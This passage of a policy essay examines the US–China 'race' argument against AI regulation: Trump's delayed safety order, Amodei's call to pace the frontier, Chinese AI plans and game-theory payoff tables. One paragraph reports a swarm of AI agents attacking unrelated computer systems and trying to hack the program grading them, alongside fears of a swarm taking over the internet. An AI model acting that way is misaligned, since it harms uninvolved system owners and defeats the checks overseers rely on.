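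The result may still weaken the companies that make that argument. In October, Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Three days after the election, the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of Leading the Future and more willing to pass strict rules for frontier models. The super PAC said that "2028 will show who actually cares", and it still had just over $20 million.

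## The 2026 safety order and the calls to slow down

Twice in 2026, leading AI companies supported some restraint on their own work, and the government cited China in reply. In May, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI oversight that OpenAI and Anthropic favoured. In September, the heads of both companies called for slower progress, and Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that America had to keep its lead. Both times, other technology leaders sided with the officials.

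### The order Trump put off in May

Trump was due to sign the order at the White House on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026) reported in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* that he thought the order "could have been a blocker".

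The draft order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had limited its release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that the draft set out "a voluntary framework" for companies to share new models with the government before release. The review could have taken up to 90 days, and the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns*, a summary of press coverage by the news aggregator Particle.

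Trump's reason doesn't fit a voluntary review very well. Companies could have declined to take part if they thought the review would make America lose its lead, and those that took part could have kept training their next models while the current ones were delayed. But companies that want government contracts may find it hard to refuse a president's request, and a company that releases a model three months late loses revenue it could have spent on research.

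David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, phoned him that day to object, according to press accounts cited in a second Fortune report. Semafor's unnamed sources said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House and found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay. The evidence for what these people told the White House is weaker than the evidence that they intervened. Trump gave China as his reason, but Sacks and the others may have persuaded him with different arguments.

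OpenAI and Anthropic supported the review even though they would have had to hand over their models. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta also train large models, so both men had a direct interest in the outcome. Sacks had invested in both companies.

Trump signed a different version on 2 June. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), the order asks companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. It also asks them to help choose "trusted partners" who will get early access, and tells several agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses. The clearest change from the reported draft is the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. In his May remarks, Trump didn't explain why a 90-day review would threaten America's lead if a 30-day review would not.

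The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already promised tests of frontier models in partnership with their developers. The order added a time limit and a stage at which the tests should happen. This was a smaller change than the "fundamental shift" from the administration's hands-off approach that Cameron described. In the summer the administration circulated a more ambitious draft order to set up a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

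### Two models offline for 18 days

That same month, the administration itself banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) noted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that it had to use export control law because America had no safety law written for AI. Rasser (2026) reported in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days.

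If a voluntary review could get in the way of America's lead, a compulsory shutdown surely could. The ban didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, but it took two of the best American models away from every customer at once. An official could defend treating the two measures differently by saying that acting occasionally against a specific danger is less burdensome than reviewing every model. That position is reasonable, but it depends on how often such dangers come up and how many of them a review would catch before customers rely on the model. The official would also be conceding that some safety measures are worth a delay, which Trump did not do in his remark in May.

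### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building better AI. His second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

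Amodei was not asking for a pause. He wanted companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuous access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
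3. America and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Companies need the government's help with the second step because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, which would let companies slow down together. By contrast, the industry's lobbyists had cited foreign competition a few years earlier to oppose stricter antitrust law.

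Amodei kept most of the China argument. He wrote that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that if they slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. The passage appears in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile commentary. Amodei thought that if China pulled ahead, it would either run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid or be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

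On this argument, the time American labs can spend on safety depends on their lead over China. If they are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months, or less if they want to keep some of that lead. Slowing China would give them more time, which is why the essay combines a slowdown at home with stricter export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, on remote access to data centres outside China, and on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

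A time budget for safety is more useful than a slogan because people can debate its size. But under this condition, American companies are allowed less time for safety as China gets closer, even though their models are becoming more dangerous. Someone also has to measure the American lead, and an error of a few months could be as large as the whole budget.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought the budget was far too small. He wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He wanted a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) was more optimistic because he thought America's real advantage was having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a research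 lead of a few months.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but objected that Amodei never explained how leading in AI would turn into military domination. The country with the best model might make fewer drones than another, and it might lose its lead with the next release. Bauschard also argued that Amodei contradicted himself by fearing that AI systems would escape human control while assuming that China's would obey its government.

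The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Amodei wrote both that China would run the same risks of losing control and that it could dominate democracies if it avoided them. The first objection is stronger. If a lead in AI brings less power than Amodei thinks, companies could slow down by more than their lead without letting China dominate.

### Who agreed, and what they gave up

Three competitors endorsed the essay within about nine hours of its release, according to a timeline in Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but that "the direction is correct". Stanciuc reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Altman also called for a compact between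 Washington and Beijing, according to Gonzalez (2026), *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*.

This reversed the position Altman took in his 2025 Senate testimony, when he opposed prior approval, and was closer to his 2023 call for licensing. Some employees at the labs had also supported the idea before their leaders took it up. Stanciuc noted that a July letter with 1,134 employee signatures had called on the government to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances.

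Sacks suspected the companies' motives. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of rules to hold back newer competitors, and wrote that AI companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Karpf made a related point from the other side of the debate in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that the race was dangerous and thought nothing about AI's future was inevitable, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't think the industry should police itself.

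A company in the lead gains if everyone agrees to slow down, because its competitors are less likely to catch up. That could explain Amodei's position, but it explains Musk's and Altman's less well, since Anthropic was beating OpenAI, according to Karpf. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If safety was the reason, the delay was a real sacrifice, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

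The best evidence of sincerity came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced what it would slow down. According to Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer who drew on Reuters, the company had adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These are small sacrifices. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors weren't worried. But Anthropic had said how long a safety measure would delay a frontier developer, which the companies that cited China against SB 1047 and other state laws rarely did.

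In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that day, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause. One of his reasons was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Washington's refusal

Reporters asked Trump about the slowdown on 13 September at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that America led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said there could be guardrails, but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Garekar reported that the next day Trump told a Los Angeles conference by phone that it was all "a hoax". He was speaking to Jensen Huang, who had also dismissed the risks of AI as overblown.

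Trump also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to raise suspicion, but such a call could equally be a reason to take the executives seriously, because they may know something about their products that worries them.

Mike Johnson used the China argument more directly, warning on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted to stop Congress from imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). By this he meant a pause in AI development, which Amodei had expressly ruled out.

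Two days later, Johnson repeated that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, but he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Sacks agreed and told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

This is hard to reconcile with the China argument. If every leading American lab slowed down by six months, China would gain six months whether the labs chose to or Congress required it. Johnson and Sacks could answer that a company knows better than Congress when a model needs more work, and can speed up again immediately if China gets close. That is a good argument for flexibility, but it concerns who should decide, not whether America can safely slow down. It also overlooks Amodei's reasons for wanting the government involved, which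 were that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and that companies that agree to slow down together may end up in court.

Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei cited him by name and agreed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but Bessent's first answer to that danger was more open-source AI. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reported that he told Congress Chinese firms were distilling closed American models. Open American models might win users away from Chinese ones, but they would also give Chinese firms American models they could use without distillation.

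He later moved closer to the companies' position. In early October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but said safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

### The reading in Chinese state media

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan reported that the state newspaper *Global Times* published the remark with comments from three Chinese researchers. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei wanted China to cooperate in the long run while using chip restrictions to slow it down and widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

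A second *Global Times* article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), treated Amodei and Johnson as two sides of one policy. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that leading companies that find it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would slow down.

A state newspaper chooses experts who agree with the government, so these articles are better evidence of Beijing's message than of what Chinese researchers think. Their main claim is right, though. Amodei wrote openly in his essay that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Ma's prediction was less accurate, since Anthropic announced a delay within three months.

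The essay's approach makes its own third step harder, because Beijing has little reason to accept limits from a country that promises to slow down only while it stays ahead and to restrict China's access to chips in the meantime. America could offer to ease the chip controls in exchange, but Amodei wanted to keep them. He told CBS News only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons.

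A less official Chinese view came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, in a personal blog post translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own programming skills within a year. He kept working on it because, if he stopped, "other companies' models would develop all the same", and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is the first step of the China argument, made from the Chinese side. Liu is one person, and he was writing about companies rather than countries. Still, if people in both countries keep going because they expect the others to, a credible agreement might change what both do.

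### Zuckerberg's accord

On 29 September, at a lunch with technology executives, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with the industry that set out voluntary commitments. Zuckerberg had come up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and *Politico* described in Stan (2026), *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*. The accord grew out of a conversation he had with Johnson the week before, when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Huang helped gather support, and two of *Politico*'s sources said that he and administration officials had also shaped the text.

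The accord calls for four layers of safety controls at AI companies, but it has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Amodei later wrote that it called for steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, so he evidently didn't see it as an attempt to block him.

Zuckerberg and Huang, who did most to bring the accord about, had not called for a slowdown. Zuckerberg had reportedly helped to stop a voluntary review in May, and Huang thought the risks were overblown. A voluntary accord could have suited them because it could answer public alarm without a law or an agreed limit on speed. This is an inference from their earlier positions, and neither man has given it as his reason.

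### Talks with Beijing

The administration was also talking to China about AI. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, Caputo and Curi reported that Washington was willing to discuss "shared risks" at talks that weekend. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged both governments to put pacing on the agenda. Johnson rejected an international agency to regulate AI but still expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another".

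Around the time of Xi's visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in his second essay. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described such a system as a future U.S. proposal, so the details were probably unsettled.

Beijing's willingness to discuss AI safety in these talks is some, though not strong, evidence against the claim that China will do as it likes whatever America does. The two governments can use a hotline to tell each other about accidents, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from training a more capable model. The two governments didn't announce any agreement on the pace of development, which was what Amodei and Altman had asked for.

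### Why officials kept the argument

Amodei's disagreement with the officials was narrower than it sounded. On the four steps of the China argument, they compare as follows:

| Step | Amodei | Trump, Johnson and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| China will build advanced AI regardless | Mostly yes, but chip controls can delay it and an agreement might limit it | Johnson assumed it; Bessent and Trump also pursued talks |
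| The leader gains a large and lasting advantage | Yes, including military domination | Yes; for Bessent, nothing else would matter |
| American rules slow only American firms | Yes, so the slowdown must stay within the lead | Yes |
| Lost speed costs more than the rule protects | No, as long as America stays ahead | Yes; Trump thought the feared harms wouldn't happen |

The main dispute is over the fourth step, and it is largely about how dangerous AI is. Trump's position hardly depends on competition with China, because if the dangers aren't real, slowing down would be wasteful even without a competitor.

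The industry had not given up the China argument. Of the three executives most prominent in the September debate, only Altman had led a company that regularly used it against American rules. Amodei had mostly used it to ask for chip controls, and he kept doing so. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, continued spending against state AI laws through the November elections.

Altman's change of position has two plausible explanations. He may have used the China argument in 2025 because it was useful, and dropped it when liability and public alarm became bigger problems for OpenAI than state laws. Or he may have seen new evidence of danger, including an attack by his own company's agents. OpenAI's problems changed and the new evidence appeared within a few months of each other, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The second explanation fits what he told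 the Senate in 2023, that licensing would become necessary as developers approached AGI.

Officials in Washington had less reason to change their minds. They had come to believe in the race years earlier, and a company could not undo that belief by changing its own position. Trump also wanted light regulation to help the economy, so he would probably have resisted a slowdown anyway.

He also heard from other executives. Sacks phoned him in May, Huang was on the line when he called the warnings a hoax, and Zuckerberg worked out the accord after talking to Johnson. This doesn't prove that access decided the outcome, since Altman and Amodei could also get the White House's attention. But it makes it unlikely that officials simply overruled the industry. They chose between two groups of executives and sided with the group asking for what they already wanted to do.

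## What China is building, and whether American restraint would change it

The China argument begins with the claim that China will build advanced AI whatever America does. That claim combines a view of what China wants with a prediction of how it would react if American firms held back. There is plenty of evidence about what China wants, but it is mixed. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, while their government mostly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices. The case for racing depends on how China would react, and there is much less evidence about that.

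### The case that China is racing

China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have since stated a more ambitious goal, to build AGI, Transformer reported. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified in April to the House select committee on competition with China.

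On 10 March 2026 Chinese developers had seven of the world's 28 "smartest" language models by one index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). They also give many of their models away. Chan testified that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Ion Stoica had expected SB 1047 to give Chinese open models the lead, and by downloads they took it without the bill.

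China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Janes reported that the plan also prioritises what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and unmanned systems. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) concluded that there are two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

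### The case that it is running a different race

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, released the country's main blueprint for AI, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative aims to put AI to use in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities* (2025). OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* gives its targets as 70% penetration of AI applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China can't meet these targets by training one exceptional model and restricting access to it. The initiative also supports research and more computing power, so Beijing is still pursuing better models.

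The Five-Year Plan's sentence on AGI is also weaker than it first looks. Caixin called the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and Trivium China took the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing was not convinced that ever-larger models were the only way forward. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which need not match people at most intellectual work. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant pointed out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another replied that Five-Year Plans usually shape the criteria for promoting officials, so even a brief mention could matter. That is a good reason to take the plan seriously, but it is much easier to judge an official on a 70% adoption target than on an instruction to explore.

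Chan told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He described China as running several other races:

- In efficiency, Chinese labs try to get more out of limited computing power. Many of their models activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI compress models by storing their numbers less precisely.
- In adoption, they release free models that developers can adapt and run on their own machines.
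- In physical integration, they put AI into cars, drones and robots. Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state-backed venture fund.

The gap in spending supports him. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan is about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of that average. The totals may not cover exactly the same things, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

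### Choice or necessity

China may spend less because it has different goals or because it can't get the chips. Chan thinks both are true. He said Chinese labs pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity", since they lack chips and capital. DeepSeek's chief executive has blamed only the lack of chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, according to IT Brief UK's report of a debate on export controls. If he is right, China's low spending is weak evidence of what its labs would do with all the chips they wanted.

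Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips in 2025, which is better evidence of choice. A government that cared above all about reaching AGI first would have let its labs buy every chip they could. Beijing gave up some speed to help its own chipmakers, which makes sense for a country that wants independence more than AGI soon, but could also make sense for one preparing for a longer race.

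Chan did liken China's push for a nearly self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. He says two rounds of American restrictions made a long-standing ambition urgent. This is the clearest example of American policy changing what China builds. But that policy was to restrict China, so it doesn't follow that Beijing would ease off if American labs restrained themselves.

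American restraint could slow China more directly by giving Chinese labs less to copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented campaigns to distil their models, and Anthropic attributed some of them to Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. A lab that trains on the outputs of American models has to wait for those models to exist. Chan cautioned that distillation helps only up to a point and that Chinese researchers are making real innovations. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow China somewhat, but by less than it slowed America.

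Chan's testimony weakens the race argument's claim of urgency more than its claim of inevitability. A country that prioritizes using AI in factories and hospitals is less likely to reach AGI first. But a government that wants AI for economic growth still has strong reason to keep building it if American labs slow down.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks Washington has misread China. In a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", he concluded that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage.

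"When the chips are down", a paper dated April 2026 that he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies used the race narrative to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Hashim is the editor of Transformer, which based much of its own history of the narrative on this paper, so the two are not independent sources.

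A year earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke had written *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for it. They thought American companies were racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

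The thesis is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accepted that the two countries would be rivals in AI for now. China's 2030 goal doesn't contradict them, because a country can want to lead in AI without planning to dominate the world through superintelligence. The AGI ambitions of Chinese executives are harder to reconcile with "almost entirely". Rendall and colleagues, who broadly agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh, also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan, with its sentence on AGI, came out after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article.

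His more important warning is that the story could be self-fulfilling. If American officials believe that China is racing, they restrict its chips, loosen rules at home and announce that they want dominance. Chinese leaders then have reason to fear what America would do with superintelligence and to start the crash programme that Americans had imagined. Americans could cite that programme as proof that they had been right. Rendall and colleagues share the worry. They don't think China is determined to race yet, but they think it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

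Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way in chips, in which American controls and Chinese retaliation drive each other. Beijing has not, at least publicly, made a concerted move to pool the country's computing power for AGI. But belief may be enough to sustain a rivalry. When a Sinica Podcast panel discussed whether "rivalry" was the right word for what is happening in technology, one answer was yes, "because both sides believe it is".

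### Why China's plans can't settle the question

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's intentions can change quickly, so Chinese documents are a poor guide to what it will do in two years. Trivium China noted that the Five-Year Plan included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months before it appeared. Beijing could decide just as quickly that AGI matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected it to, and warned in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* that "China isn't at all out of the game yet".

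China wouldn't publish a secret military programme in its Five-Year Plan. Chinese labs could also become dangerous competitors without any national plan for AGI. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute argued that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs could probably follow closely. Companies run the American effort too. When a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, OpenAI was already trying to build it.

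The capability point is the strongest of these. Chan thinks the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more", so Beijing would not be starting from far behind if it changed its mind.

Secrecy is less of a problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see. It concedes that hiding one would become easier if developers learned to train a model across many sites or with far less computing power. Smuggling of Nvidia's chips also suggests that a lot of hardware can get past American controls, even if analysts eventually notice.

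But the point about changing intentions also undermines the inevitability claim. What America does might lead Chinese leaders to hold back, just as it might lead them to start racing. The reply shows that China could race, which is a good reason to watch it closely, but not that China would race whatever America does.

### A race in numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show what would have to be true for China to accelerate "regardless" of what the United States does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The example below uses the report's formulas with invented numbers.

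Suppose building AGI first is worth 100 points to a country and coming second is worth 20. If both countries restrain themselves or both race, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, its chance rises to 80%. If either one races, a catastrophe also becomes more likely, which takes the same number of points from both countries.

Suppose first that this danger lowers each country's payoff by 10 points. If both countries restrain themselves, each can expect 50% of 100 plus 50% of 20, or 60. A country that races alone can expect 80% of 100 plus 20% of 20, minus 10, or 74. The other country gets 26. If both race, each gets 50. In each cell, America's payoff comes first.

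| Danger costs 10 | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| America races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

America does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if China races. The same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. In this case China will build regardless, and an agreement to hold back would fail unless someone could punish cheating.

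Now suppose the danger costs 40 points and nothing else changes.

| Danger costs 40 | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| America races | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

If China races, America should still race, because its payoff is 20 instead of −4. But if China holds back, America now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 60 instead of 44. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Each country races only if it expects the other to, so an argument for racing fails if it assumes that China will build whatever America does.

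Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, and being first is worth 80 points more than being second, so racing alone gains the country 24 points before counting the danger. Racing is always the best choice only if the danger subtracts less than 24 points. The claim that a race is inevitable therefore holds only if the prize is large and the danger is comparatively small.

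Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, racing to build it would also endanger the country that tried. Its developers could lose control of it, and it could then destroy their own country. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of it might gain enough power to end democracy at home. This is a strong objection to racing if the winner would dominate the world, and a weaker one if the winner would gain only an ordinary commercial or military advantage, though in that case there is also less to gain from winning.

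*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, expresses the same switch as a probability of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing stops being the best choice regardless of what the other side does once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. The post assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The threshold would be higher for a reader who thinks that world would be much worse than today's, for example because people would miss out on new medicines.

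### What leaders believe

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments assess the danger in the same way, but they may not. Trump has called the warnings "a hoax", so his view matches the first table. The LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. A speech is weak evidence of what a leader believes, but suppose Xi's view matches the second table. Trump would then race whatever China did, and Xi would race only because he expected that, since 20 is better than −4.

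Trust matters too, though it needn't be complete. In the second table, America should hold back if it thinks China is more than 60% likely to do the same. If the danger subtracts 80 points instead of 40, a 30% chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about treaties, arguing that the worse a race would be, the less reliable the inspections have to be.

Even if China were certain to race, America might do better by staying out. In both tables America does better by racing, but only because of the assumption that one racing country causes all the danger and a second adds none. Suppose instead that the danger subtracts 40 points when one country races and 70 when both do. If China races, America then gets −10 by joining in and −4 by staying out. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before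 their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and other cities' hurry is a poor reason to want the biggest one.

The model treats the two countries as equals, but America is ahead and might stay ahead while building carefully. If so, it would gain less from racing. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies make many of the choices.

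Abraham and colleagues also tried a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation lasts more easily in that version if careful development pays well in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. China's focus on adoption is encouraging because China already expects to profit from ordinary AI, but faster progress leaves less time for those profits to matter.

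### How to tell which game it is

Mutual racing is a stable outcome in both tables, so the fact that American and Chinese labs are working as fast as they can doesn't show that racing is in either country's interest. Finding out requires seeing what one side does when the other credibly holds back, or at least what it does when racing would mean giving up something else it wants.

| What to watch | If China would race regardless | If China would rather both held back |
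|---|---|---|
| American labs verifiably slow down for several months | Chinese labs keep up their largest training runs and close the gap | Chinese labs slow down by more than having less to copy would explain |
| America offers mutual inspections | Beijing refuses, or accepts and cheats | Beijing accepts and complies |
| Chinese labs can get many more chips | Most go into a few enormous training runs | Most go into everyday uses |
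| State control of computing power | Beijing gathers it into a secret project | It stays spread across companies and regions |

None of these signs would be conclusive. Even if Beijing wanted the agreement, it might refuse inspections for fear of revealing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research that found this fear to be the main obstacle to arms control. The third and fourth signs are about China's aim, so they would show whether it was racing but not whether it would stop if America did.

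The evidence so far slightly favours the right-hand column. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, has not gathered the country's computing power into one project and has agreed to talk about shared risks. In February 2025 Chinese specialists, with their government's support, launched a safety association that proposed international cooperation to prevent serious harm from AI. But the most informative test, in the first row, hasn't happened. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short, and involves too few labs, for anyone to conclude much from China's response.

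A conditional offer would test the claim at less risk. Washington could promise to limit the largest American training runs for as long as inspectors confirmed that China was doing the same. If China refused or cheated, American labs could go back to full speed, having lost at most the time it took to find out.

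## Whether American rules would cost the lead

Even if China would build advanced AI whatever America did, the case against a given rule would still depend on the other three steps of the China argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) tests three assumptions that closely match those steps. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of dropping safeguards to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safeguards slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty development takes away. He concludes that all three assumptions are false, but his evidence against the first is much better than his evidence against the second.

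### The size of the lead

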